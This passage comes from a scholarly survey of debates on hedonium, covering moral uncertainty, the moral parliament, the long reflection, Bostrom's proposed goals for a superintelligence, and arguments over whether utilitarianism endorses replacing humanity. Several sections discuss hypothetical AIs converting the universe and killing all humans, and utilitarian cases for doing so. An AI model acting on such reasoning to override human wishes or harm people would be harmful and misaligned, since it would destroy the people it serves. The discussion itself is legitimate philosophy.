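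The Eudaimonians' best strategy is to behave like Locusts at first. They send out probes at top speed, use captured stars to build more probes, and begin creating happy people only when there is little left to reach. They only have to add instructions for creating those people eventually. A probe already needs a vast amount of data to navigate and build factories, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would increase its data by perhaps a billionth and slow it by a trillionth. By that estimate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

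In an infinite universe, even that difference in speed would eventually stop the slower civilisation from expanding, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. But cosmic expansion limits both civilisations to galaxies within some billions of light-years, so they run out of galaxies to reach long before the difference matters. If they split those galaxies evenly, the result is half as good as if the Eudaimonians had been alone.

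The probes also have to keep their original goals. Living things change their goals over many generations through mutation, but computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any errors. One reader pointed out that the strategy requires much foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human.

Civilisations in a close race might also dismantle whole galaxies for a tiny increase in speed, which the economist Robin Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. Shulman granted that the Eudaimonians would have to do some of this early on. But extra speed gains them less as the reachable universe fills up, and they have no reason to burn the last stars they settle.

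Hedonic Treader, still unconvinced, wondered whether colonists could defend their stars against attackers and whether the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman expected the probes to be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little computing power to support suffering compared with what the colonists would build later. The strategy works equally well for people who want to produce hedonium, since a probe's last instruction doesn't affect its speed. Pearce asked which side would win if the Eudaimonians' rivals were classical utilitarians launching a shockwave. By Shulman's argument, neither would have much advantage, and each would end up with roughly the stars it reached first.

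### Many mediocre planets

Writers on hedonium generally imagined colonists converting each planet as thoroughly as physics allows. Trammell's *The potatium shockwave* (2019) argued that this could be a mistake if improving intense experiences takes more and more resources. Robots maximizing total wellbeing might do better to convert only part of each planet before moving on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of robots takes one year to reach a new planet and another to fill it with mild contentment, worth 50 units a year. Raising the planet to perfect bliss, worth 100 units a year, takes nine more years. The robots could perfect one planet in 11 years, for 100 units a year, or make five planets mildly content in 10 years, for 250 units a year. As long as there are new planets to reach, they create more value by moving on than by making the last improvements to each one.

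The result changes when the robots run out of planets to settle. If they can reach only those five, their best option after the tenth year is to go back and perfect them. Trammell concluded that over a limited period, robots would generally push their planets to higher levels, because spreading further brings diminishing returns. The limit on colonisation that saves Shulman's Eudaimonians therefore also makes it more likely that the robots will eventually produce something closer to true hedonium.

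Trammell's argument gives little reason to think humans would be safe in the meantime. The robots would settle for mediocre experiences because these take few resources to produce, and producing even mild contentment in a human takes far more.

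## 2009–2020: moral uncertainty and keeping options open

The utilitarians who discussed hedonium on LessWrong and Felicifia mostly took one theory of value for granted and asked what followed from it. Someone who finds hedonism plausible but isn't convinced also has to consider that it may be false. If it is, and she has helped turn the universe into hedonium, nobody will be left to correct the mistake, because minds in uniform bliss can't reconsider anything.

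In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used this kind of doubt as an argument for preventing existential risk. He suggested that our understanding of what is valuable may well be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is "a great option value in preserving", and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future by it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until you know more, as when a traveller pays extra for a ticket she can change. Bostrom had aimed his 2003 argument for safety at utilitarians, but this one also appeals to people who don't know what the galaxies should be filled with.

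### The long reflection

In interviews in 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that humanity should think about the question for a very long time before committing the stars to a particular purpose. Once the risk of extinction was close to zero, perhaps ten billion people could debate it for 10,000 years, or even a million. He called this the long reflection and compared it to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. Little would be lost by waiting, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. MacAskill expected us to find serious errors in our present morality, since even Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally committed, defended slavery.

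Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, observes that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries, then turns to the billions of animals in the modern meat industry. His strategy for humanity has three phases, which the EA Forum post *What is existential security* quotes from the book. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, then undertake the long reflection, and finally achieve its potential. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description of the second phase as a time to consider "what we truly desire" and which future would best realise our potential.

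MacAskill also considered handing the question to machines. He was sympathetic to the idea that moral truths exist, but thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky had wanted something very close to that in 1998. MacAskill would have AIs offer arguments and leave the judgments to humans, at least at first. (Yudkowsky's 2004 plan to extrapolate human wishes has a similar aim, but a machine would predict where our reflection would lead, so nobody would have to wait for it.)

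The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 essay. It would be hard to enforce. A single group that launched self-copying probes could decide the matter for everyone, so somebody would have to stop all such groups for thousands of years. A government powerful enough to do that might itself close off our options. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* mentions a related objection that if there is a tension between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open, it may not make sense to treat them as separate stages with one taking precedence.

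### Weighing theories by their probability

The simplest rule for making decisions under moral uncertainty is to follow whichever theory you think most likely, but the result depends on how you count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 10% to egoism. If she divides her 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%. Egoism is now the theory she thinks most likely, so under this rule she has to act selfishly even though she is 90% sure that egoism is wrong.

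A method with more support among philosophers treats moral uncertainty like ordinary risk. For each option, you multiply its value on each theory by your credence in that theory (how probable you think it is), then add the results. You choose the option with the highest total. Similarly, you probably lock your bicycle even though theft is unlikely on any given day, because losing it would be far worse than the trouble of locking it.

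Suppose someone with 10% credence in total hedonism and 90% in a view that prizes human survival has 100 star systems to allocate. All the numbers here except the credences are invented. A system full of humans yields 1 unit of pleasure, and a system of hedonium yields 1,000. On the survival view, a future with humans in every system is worth 10,000 of the same units, and one with humans in a single system is worth 9,500, because it matters most that humanity exists at all.

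| | On total hedonism (10%) | On the survival view (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonium in all 100 systems** | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| **Humans in all 100 systems** | 100 | 10,000 | 9,010 |
| **Hedonium in 99, humans in 1** | 99,001 | 9,500 | 18,450 |

The division wins easily because both theories rate it highly. But if they had each rated it at only 40% of their best outcome, it could not have won at any credences, because one of the extremes would always have had a higher expected value. Newberry and Ord consider this a weakness of the method, since a compromise acceptable to both sides often seems wiser than an outcome that one side finds barely conscionable.

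The table also relies on an exchange rate between the two theories, and it is hard to say where that rate should come from. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare 4 people at level 50 with 16 people at level 25. The larger group has 200 more units in total, but its average is 25 lower. If you give equal credence to the total and average views, the larger group's expected value is higher by 87.5. But the average view implies only that one average is twice the other. You could just as well write the averages as 50 million and 25 million, and then the smaller group has the higher expected value.

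One solution is to find a case on which the theories agree and use it as the common unit. Someone torn between the total view and a person-affecting view can assume that a benefit to a person alive now has the same value on both. Another solution is to rescale each theory so that the difference in value between its best and worst options is the same. Some philosophers think the theories can't be put on a common scale, and if they are right, nobody can use this method.

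### How a small credence can decide everything

Suppose there are 10,000 star systems instead of 100, and the division again gives humans 1% of them. The stakes are now a hundred times higher for the hedonist but unchanged on the survival view, because humanity either exists or doesn't. Hedonium everywhere has an expected value of 1,000,000, compared with 998,560 for the division and 10,000 for humans everywhere. The credence in hedonism needed for hedonium everywhere to beat humans everywhere falls from about 9% to 0.1%.

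Greaves and Ord prove a general result of this kind. They consider someone who divides her credence among the total view, the average view, theories on which each extra person adds less value than the one before, and person-affecting views. She faces one of three choices: whether to add a single person whose life is worth living but below average, whether to improve present lives at some risk of extinction, or whether to make present people worse off in order to settle other planets. In each case, any nonzero credence in the total view settles the choice if the population is large enough. They say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals.

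This happens when the stakes on the total view keep growing relative to the stakes on opposing theories, and the exchange rate between the theories stays the same as the population changes. In the extinction and settlement cases, the stakes on the total view grow without limit as the future population grows, while the stakes on the opposing theories stay below a fixed limit. An opposing theory could avoid being outweighed only if its stakes also grew without limit, and Greaves and Ord doubt that this is true of any plausible theory in their cases.

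They allow one partial exception, for critical-level views, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view acts as though she had 50% credence in a critical-level view with a fifth of that threshold. If the extra lives would be mediocre, or if she gives a lot of credence to high thresholds, large populations can count against an option.

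Realistic populations may well be large enough. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people per century, and that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If a unit of welfare for a living person counts equally on both views, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. The total view then outweighs the person-affecting view if credence in it is at least about 1% as large. In their settlement example, humans spread to 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, and the ratio is 100 million to one.

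In those two cases the total view favors protecting humanity's future, but once hedonium is possible, the same arithmetic supports replacing humanity. A person who spent this century guarding against extinction because of a 1% credence in the total view might have to spend the next one preparing for that replacement, even though her credences hadn't changed.

The result depends on what has value on the survival view. If every system full of humans were worth 100 units on that view, its stakes would grow as fast as hedonism's, and hedonism would still need a credence of about 9% however many systems there were. The result also depends on how much room humans ask for. The expected loss from sparing one system is about 100 units whether there are 100 systems or a trillion, because the loss is 999 units on the hedonist view and that view has a credence of 10%. On the invented figures, that is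 a small loss in exchange for human survival.

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a star could support 10²⁵ computer-run people. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, enough for 5 × 10¹⁵ of them. If each moral view is weighted by our credence in it, a 10% credence that their lives matter as much as ours counts for 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, and a 90% credence that only the eight billion people now alive matter counts for about 7 × 10⁹. The total view outweighs the person-affecting view by a factor of about 70,000, even with only the Earth's share of the sunlight at stake. Under this method, moral uncertainty can completely fail to protect humanity.

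Greaves and Ord accept that it is sometimes right to take this as proof that the method is wrong. A minute credence that it is extremely good to set cats on fire shouldn't govern your life, and you shouldn't give your wallet to an unarmed stranger who promises to use secret powers to reward you with any amount of utility you name. But people are right to insure their homes against unlikely fires, so the method's failure in extreme cases isn't a reason to reject it entirely.

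Greaves and Ord think their extinction and settlement cases are more like insurance, for two reasons. First, the total view is a serious theory, and an honest enquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence. Second, its advice in those cases isn't repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad. The first reason also applies to hedonium, at least for someone who takes hedonism seriously, but the second doesn't, because most people find the prospect of replacing humanity appalling. So a person could agree with Greaves and Ord about extinction without accepting that a 1% credence is enough to justify replacing humanity with hedonium.

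She could also change the exchange rate, for example by scoring each theory's worst option 0 and its best 1. The division then scores about 0.95, humans everywhere 0.9 and hedonium everywhere 0.1, whether there are 100 systems or 10,000. But the scores depend on which options are listed. Adding a universe of dolorium, which neither side would choose, would stretch the hedonist's scale and give the hedonist less influence over the other choices. Greaves and Ord report that the total view can still overpower its rivals under some methods of this kind, though in more complex circumstances.

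### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, Bostrom (2009) had already sketched a method that avoids exchange rates. You imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom had been developing the idea with Ord, and called it a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

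In an ordinary parliament, a party with 51% of the seats can ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but because the delegates don't know this, even large parties try to win over small ones. In his example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to existential risk research, because the utilitarian delegates would give up everything else to get that.

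In the star-system example, 10 delegates represent hedonism and 90 represent the survival view. If they can't agree, they expect a 10% chance of hedonium everywhere and a 90% chance of humans everywhere. The hedonists value that lottery at 10,090 and the survival delegates value it at 9,000. The division is worth 99,001 to the hedonists and 9,500 to the survival delegates, who would give up 99 systems to avoid a 10% chance of extinction. All 100 delegates vote for the division because both groups value it more than the lottery.

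They might also agree on a different deal, since the hedonists would accept anything that gave them more than 10 systems and the survival delegates could hold out for a better offer. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose a future with humans in 10 systems is worth 9,800 on the survival view. The hedonists then gain 79,920 and the survival delegates 800, for a product of about 64 million. If humans get one system, the gains are 88,911 and 500 and the product is about 44 million, so Nash's rule favours giving humans 10. The rule doesn't require comparing the two scales, because multiplying all the hedonists' values by a million would multiply both products by a million and leave their order the same.

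The parliament therefore protects humans much better than expected value does, because having more stars at stake doesn't give the hedonists more delegates. Humans would keep a system even if the credences were reversed, because 90 hedonist delegates would rather give up one system than accept a 10% chance of losing every system. The hedonists would prefer the lottery to giving up a whole system only if credence in the survival view fell below 1%.

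In their 2021 report, Newberry and Ord developed the idea further and named the voting rule "proportional chances voting". They test it with the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly objects to. She would probably also choose the curry if she maximised expected value.

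The parliament's majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A then beats B by two to one, B beats C and C beats A, so the choice depends on which pair the delegates consider. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect, but one that is almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They note that Beckstead had shown a similar dilemma for ordinary uncertainty, where every method is either reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent in this way.

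The outcome also depends on how much the delegates decide at once. If they expected a separate lottery for each of the 100 systems, about 90 would go to humans and extinction would be almost impossible. The survival delegates would then have little reason to give up 99 of them. Newberry and Ord say that bundling all of a person's choices into one vote would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the result. They suggest using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament. This is sensible advice for everyday choices, but it isn't much help in allocating star systems, where the future of humanity might depend on whether the delegates vote on the systems together or separately.

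The bargaining takes place inside one person's head, so it can guide what she supports but can't bind anyone else. A committed hedonist who controls the probes has no pro-survival delegates to satisfy. Recent writers have proposed real trade between people with different moral views, which would give the other side something to bargain with.

### What waiting protects

A parliament can be used to decide what to do under today's credences. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill would rather improve those credences before doing anything irreversible. The example with 100 systems gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If reflection revealed which view was right and people acted on it, the expected value would be 19,000 units (a 10% chance of 100,000 and a 90% chance of 10,000). That is 9,000 more than immediate conversion to hedonium, but only 550 more than immediate division.

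These figures assume that reflection succeeds. If it might fail, and failure would leave nothing of value on either view, then waiting beats immediate conversion when its chance of success is above 53%, but beats the division only when that chance is above 97%. Option value is therefore a good argument against turning everything into hedonium now, but a much weaker one against a settlement that both sides already like.

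Reflection can fail because the people who eventually decide choose badly, or because they choose well but no longer have the power to act. People who mainly want to prevent suffering object to the option value argument on these grounds. They point out that careful, compassionate philosophers who control the future and are willing to change course would avoid most terrible outcomes anyway. The futures to worry about are the ones where nobody like that is in charge, and keeping humanity alive does little by itself to prevent those. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects more broadly to caring only about existential risk. That focus would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, but many actions can affect the long-term future in other ways. For example, a surviving humanity could adopt a mediocre moral code early on and never examine it again.

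Option value is also a reason to preserve whoever does the deliberating, but they needn't be human. MacAskill was open to a gradual transfer of decisions from humans to artificial agents, perhaps over a very long time. If digital philosophers understood every human concern and reasoned better than we do, the ability to recognise value and act on it could survive the death of the last human. There would still be a reason to keep some humans alive while the inquiry continued if they were a source of evidence about value that no model could fully replace, but perhaps only a few thousand would be needed.

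Even that reason is temporary, because people who propose a long reflection hope that it will find the answer. If the answer were that only total pleasure matters, there would be no benefit in keeping the question open, no delegates would be left to bargain for survival, and those who had waited 10,000 years to be sure would have to begin the conversion to utilitronium. If the inquiry never reached agreement, MacAskill imagined a compromise in which part of civilisation pursued art and flourishing and other parts pursued pure bliss, so humans might keep a place permanently.

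## 2014: Bostrom's proposal to keep one galaxy for humanity

MacAskill wanted humans to make the moral judgments themselves, at least at first. Four years before MacAskill's interviews, Bostrom (2014) published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might surpass human intelligence and how their makers could control them. In it he asked what goal to give an AI powerful enough to decide the universe's future. One option he considered was to leave the moral judgments to the AI. This is close to Yudkowsky's 1998 plan and has the same drawback, that the right thing to do might be to kill everyone.

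### Defining pleasure in code

Suppose the programmers are hedonists who want the AI to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. No programming language has a word for pleasure, so they would have to define it, ultimately in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. To do that, they might first have to solve some old problems in the philosophy of mind.

Bostrom warned that, to get as much pleasure as possible from its resources, the AI would leave out everything its definition of pleasure didn't require. It might simulate only a brain's reward circuits, without memory, perception or language. It might model those circuits coarsely, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, or make many minds share most of their machinery. These shortcuts could greatly increase the amount of pleasure, but if the definition is wrong, they could also eliminate it. The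 AI would then fill the galaxies with unconscious computations, which Bostrom thought would be worth as much as trillions of copies of a smiley-face sticker.

He was also unsure how desirable the successful version would be. A hedonist needn't share that doubt, because she thinks nothing of value is lost as long as the pleasure remains. But she can't tell which shortcuts are safe without a correct theory of consciousness, and an AI with the wrong theory would have no reason to stop at the safe ones.

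### Doing what is right, or only what is permitted

Bostrom therefore favoured giving the AI a procedure for working out its values. One such procedure is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Another, which Bostrom called "moral rightness", gives the AI the goal of doing what is morally right and relies on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. If the AI concludes that there are no objective moral truths, it falls back on extrapolated volition or shuts itself down.

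This plan has a fallback in case nothing objectively matters, and unlike Yudkowsky's, it doesn't rely on a superintelligence coming to care about morality by itself. The AI's makers still have to specify what "morally right" means, but Bostrom thought this might be no harder than doing the same for "more the people we wished we were". An AI that understood ordinary language might learn what both phrases mean.

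Moral rightness also has advantages over extrapolated volition. The programmers would not have to decide whose wishes count or how widely people must agree. If humanity's considered wishes turned out to be cruel, the AI would not carry them out. It would also give digital minds whatever consideration they deserve, even if humans would rather give them none.

An AI that does what is morally right might be very bad for us. Bostrom's "moral permissibility" proposal is meant to reduce this danger. The AI's instruction is to choose, from the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. The AI should shut down if the instruction has no clear meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if its makers acted impermissibly in creating it.

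The value of this protection depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, many actions are permissible and the AI can choose among them according to human wishes. Hedonistic total utilitarianism permits only the best action, which leaves human wishes almost no role. If that theory is true and the AI knows it, then under either proposal the AI would probably convert the accessible universe into hedonium and kill all of us, because simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Our deaths would also deprive us of the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given us.

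Taken literally, the shutdown clause might save humanity. Bostrom wanted the AI to judge its makers' decision by all the facts, even those they couldn't have known. Under a theory that permits only the best action, their decision was permissible only if no alternative would have turned out better. It would almost certainly fail that test, and the AI would switch itself off. But Bostrom also told the AI to follow the intended meaning of the instruction, and he presumably didn't intend the clause to cancel nearly every project.

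### One galaxy in a hundred billion

Bostrom's answer was that the AI could do almost as much good while leaving us alive. It could convert everything except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. That would leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. In our own galaxy, humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into "beatific posthuman spirits". (Pearce had already suggested sparing the inhabited region.)

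By Bostrom's count, a hedonist who agrees to this gives up about one part in a hundred billion of what she wanted. The true fraction may be larger. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe contains 170 billion bright galaxies and 6 × 10²² stars, but that signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ of those stars, or one in thirty, because the expansion of space carries the rest out of reach. If the reachable galaxies are typical, about six billion of them are bright, and the hedonist gives up about one part in six billion.

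The loss is enormous in absolute terms. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and by Bostrom's 2003 estimate each could support 10²⁵ simulated people, for a total of at least 10³⁶. A strict maximiser might object that humans don't need so much. Reserving only the solar system would reduce the loss by a factor of at least 100 billion and still leave humans with about two billion times the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, though Bostrom's larger reserve would give our descendants room to expand.

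### Häggström's objection

Bostrom wrote that he would be inclined to prefer the reserve. He admitted that anyone who does so lacks an "unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly". Someone with such a preference would consider her own survival only when choosing between equally permissible actions. But Bostrom thought that preferring the reserve was still "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

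Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disputed this. He imagined Bostrom doing the last bit of programming and choosing between a universe of hedonium and one with a reserve in the Milky Way. Häggström argued that what happens everywhere else is irrelevant, since the two worlds differ only in the Milky Way. By choosing the reserve, he argued, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would be far more immoral than any other act in the history of our planet. Häggström suggested that excusing this loss because it is a tiny fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

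Bostrom is right about what total utilitarianism implies. The theory adds up welfare, so a galaxy of hedonium is worth the same whether there are a hundred billion others or none.

But the size of the fraction does matter for judging the chooser's priorities. If she prefers the reserve, she values human survival more than one galaxy of hedonium, but she might not give up half the universe for it. If she would let humanity die rather than give up that much, she does place great weight on morality. Bostrom's claim is therefore defensible as a description of her priorities, though her choice is still a vast wrong by the theory she accepts.

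The comparison with murder also leaves out the difference between killing beings and never creating them. If Bostrom chose the reserve, the extra happy beings in Häggström's example would never exist, whereas the alternative would kill everyone now alive. Most people would care about that difference, but a hedonistic total utilitarian cares only about how it affects the total.

Häggström admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for the reserve. He didn't know what he would do in that position, and thought he might even be seduced by the argument from fractions.

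He also described a case where that argument would not help. Suppose the AI discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. Many people say they are mostly happy, but we might have evolved to be mistaken about this. The best possible total would then be zero, and the AI would try to exterminate all sentient life, including any in a reserve, which would contain all the remaining suffering in the universe.

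### A moral argument, a bargain or partiality

Bostrom's own words mostly support reading the reserve as an admission of partiality towards humanity. He assumed for the sake of argument that hedonistic utilitarianism was true, so he couldn't appeal to doubts about it. The reserve is wrong under that theory, but he said he wanted it anyway because of how much we would otherwise lose. He had told Yudkowsky much the same in 1998. He later became warier of favouring our own kind. Bostrom (2024) warned in the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other life from Earth "may be objectionable and unwise", and compared it to selfishness. His earlier proposal favours us, but not exclusively, since it gives away nearly everything.

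*Superintelligence* also gives a moral argument for compromise. If the best plan demands so much that nobody will adopt it, promoting one that is almost as good but more likely to be adopted may do more good. Bostrom added that this needn't be dishonest, since you can openly say that the ideal would be better. But like Pearce's compromise, this gives a hedonist a reason to spare us only while she needs other people's cooperation. An AI with the goal of doing what is right wouldn't need it and would convert the Milky Way too, so the programmers would have to write the exception into its goals.

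The bargain would be between humans, since the minds that might have filled the Milky Way don't exist and can't negotiate. (Shulman and Bostrom later considered how to divide resources with super-beneficiaries who do exist.)

In *Superintelligence 24*, a LessWrong reading-group discussion of these pages, one commenter was shocked by Häggström's objection and thought it inhuman to deny us a single galaxy after we had got everything else right. He argued that we might still be unsure about morality, that people might be more likely to build a good AI if they expected to keep something, and that the universe might be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of good would make no moral difference. Another reader pointed out that, by the last argument, every finite action would be pointless. The second argument repeats Bostrom's bargain. Moral uncertainty is a better reason, but it changes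 the case from one where we know that hedonism is true to one where we don't.

Another commenter liked dividing the galaxies because the AI would then have no single point of failure. This fits Bostrom's warning about reward circuits. If the AI has misunderstood pleasure, the Milky Way might be the only galaxy left with anything of value in it. That possibility is a good reason to spare the Milky Way for anyone who wants to be sure something good survives, but not for someone who simply maximises expected welfare. If the possible gain is large enough, she would convert the Milky Way too, even though the value of every other galaxy already depends on the same theory of pleasure.

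The same commenter noticed that some moral views can't coexist even in separate galaxies. If people in one galaxy prize noble struggle and suffer for it, a negative utilitarian in another will still object to their suffering. The reserve would raise the same problem unless its inhabitants abolished suffering.

The organiser's notes in *Superintelligence 24* suggest that we may not need to choose in advance between morality and our own wishes, because an AI that carried out our extrapolated volition would look into objective morality if we cared about it.

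### The cosmic genie

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes a thought experiment in which humans can't delegate the problem in this way. They find a genie that will grant one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, across the whole accessible universe. The genie can't reason about morality, so they can tell it to maximise expected utility, but not to do whatever is right. They therefore have to choose the moral framework themselves.

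The choice leads to what Baum and Owe call the Difficult Question. If we could replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect, and all humans would die as a result, should we do it? They find the arguments against favouring any species for its own sake "absolutely compelling", which makes it harder for them to answer no. They would preserve the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearrange the rest of the cosmos for the greatest moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be and whether to maximise happiness, biodiversity or something else.

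They argue that both sides would lose very little. Even if the reserve were the whole Milky Way, almost everything would still be available for improvement, and life on Earth has so far sent only five probes towards interstellar space. A compromise could also prevent a war between people who disagree about an irreversible decision. They concede that an agreement between humans wouldn't be entirely fair, because the beings whose existence depends on it can't take part.

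Baum and Owe read Bostrom as making a similar moral compromise. But Bostrom assumed that one theory was true and admitted that he would depart from it, while Baum and Owe want to balance moral views when nobody knows which is correct. Their compromise therefore more plausibly counts as a moral argument.

They also suggest that the division might be the best outcome. Preserving existing life may have a value of its own, which could exceed the gains from optimisation on Earth but not on lifeless planets. If so, replacing humans wouldn't be better in every morally relevant respect, so this suggestion avoids the Difficult Question without answering it. They admit that they "cannot definitively reject" the argument for optimising the Earth too, and conclude that the case for their division is strong but not definitive. In *Publications*, Baum lists an article with the same title, under his name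 alone, in the April 2026 volume of the journal *Futures*.

The Difficult Question could also arise again for our successors. If an AI discovered a better way to create value after converting thousands of galaxies, it would have to decide whether to replace the beings it had made there with happier ones. Baum and Owe suggest that it could leave those galaxies alone and use the new method only beyond them, repeating this after each discovery. A strict maximiser would object every time, and the reserves might eventually take up much more than one galaxy in a hundred billion.

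## 2019–2025: whether utilitarianism permits killing and replacing everyone

Baum and Owe would leave the Earth to humans and other existing life, but strict total utilitarianism gives no reason to do so. It would require painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if that were possible. Knutsson (2019) used this implication in *The world destruction argument* to defend negative utilitarianism, Pearce's theory, which philosophers had long treated as the dangerous form of utilitarianism.

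The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that someone who wants only to minimise suffering should destroy the world if she gets the chance. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this against his own view in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. In 2013 Ord wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)".

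Many who made this objection were sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson answered them with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Negative utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right in some situations.
2. Traditional utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone would be right in some situations, for example when beings with more total welfare would replace them.
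3. The replies that traditional utilitarians can give work at least as well for negative utilitarians.

So the objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described the replacement problem in 1984, but Knutsson found that academics had barely mentioned it since.

The first two premises follow from the definitions, as an example with invented numbers shows.

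| | Happiness | Suffering | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity continues** | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| **Happier beings replace humanity** | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| **Nobody is left** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian ranks replacing everyone first and an empty world last, while a negative utilitarian reverses this ranking because the successors would suffer more in total than we would. Each therefore favours a mass killing that the other condemns.

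Both theories can require killing everyone even when the present world is good. A negative utilitarian would have to kill everyone in a paradise to prevent one mild headache. A traditional utilitarian would have to kill everyone in a paradise free of suffering if their replacements would be very slightly happier in total. Knutsson adds that theories that value things besides welfare can have the same problem. If beauty also counts, the best act might be to replace us with a happier and more beautiful world.

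### Three replies

The dispute is over the third premise. A utilitarian could reply that killing everyone would not be so terrible if enough good came of it. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, wrote in 2016 of successors who would be wiser and more peaceful than we are, and imagined a night sky where every light is a "blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö favoured replacing humans but not, as far as Knutsson knew, killing them. A negative utilitarian can answer by imagining future torturers who cause far worse pain than any in the past.

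Knutsson thinks the negative utilitarian has the better case here, because killing to prevent harm is easier to justify than killing to create happiness. We put down badly injured animals, and we let police officers shoot people who are about to kill. But euthanasia benefits the animal that dies, and the officer shoots the attacker. Killing everyone to spare future victims would also kill innocent people who want to live, so these examples do little to justify it.

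Knutsson also denies that positive welfare exists. When he examines his own best moments, he finds mainly relief. If he were right, the two theories would coincide, because total welfare would consist only of suffering, counted as negative. Most traditional utilitarians will say they have felt happiness, and Knutsson admits he is unsure what more he could say to them.

Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson finds reasons for this under both negative and traditional utilitarianism. A negative utilitarian might worry that if only humans died, more wild animals would live and suffer. A traditional utilitarian who used AI to replace humanity might fail and create vast suffering, or lose the chance of a good future. Both kinds of utilitarian also have reasons to cooperate with people who have other values.

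AI affects the two theories differently. Knutsson thought nuclear war would probably not kill everyone and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. AI was a more feasible route to extinction, but it was also more likely to fill space with new sentient beings, which a negative utilitarian fears and a traditional utilitarian may want. Developing AI also looks less suspicious than developing a pathogen, because AI has obvious benefits. Knutsson still judged it about equally likely that each theory would one day recommend killing everyone, and didn't claim to have settled the matter. This reply only predicts that the situation won't arise, and the prediction becomes less reliable as AI improves.

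The last reply is that utilitarians shouldn't calculate the consequences of every choice, because they may do more good by following firm rules, such as respecting everyone's right not to be killed. Knutsson has three answers. First, killing everyone would still be right according to the theory, even if a person with good habits wouldn't do it. Second, the best habits vary from person to person, and it might be best for a president or the head of a company to be ready to make an exception. Third, if utilitarians should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high. An absolute right not to be killed would rule out the replacement, but accepting one means giving up utilitarianism.

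Knutsson's argument is about whether total or negative utilitarianism is worse, so you could accept all of it and reject both. But it succeeds against total utilitarians who dismiss negative utilitarianism because following it would mean destroying the world. They need to explain why killing everyone to create more happiness is more acceptable.

### Valuing each person separately

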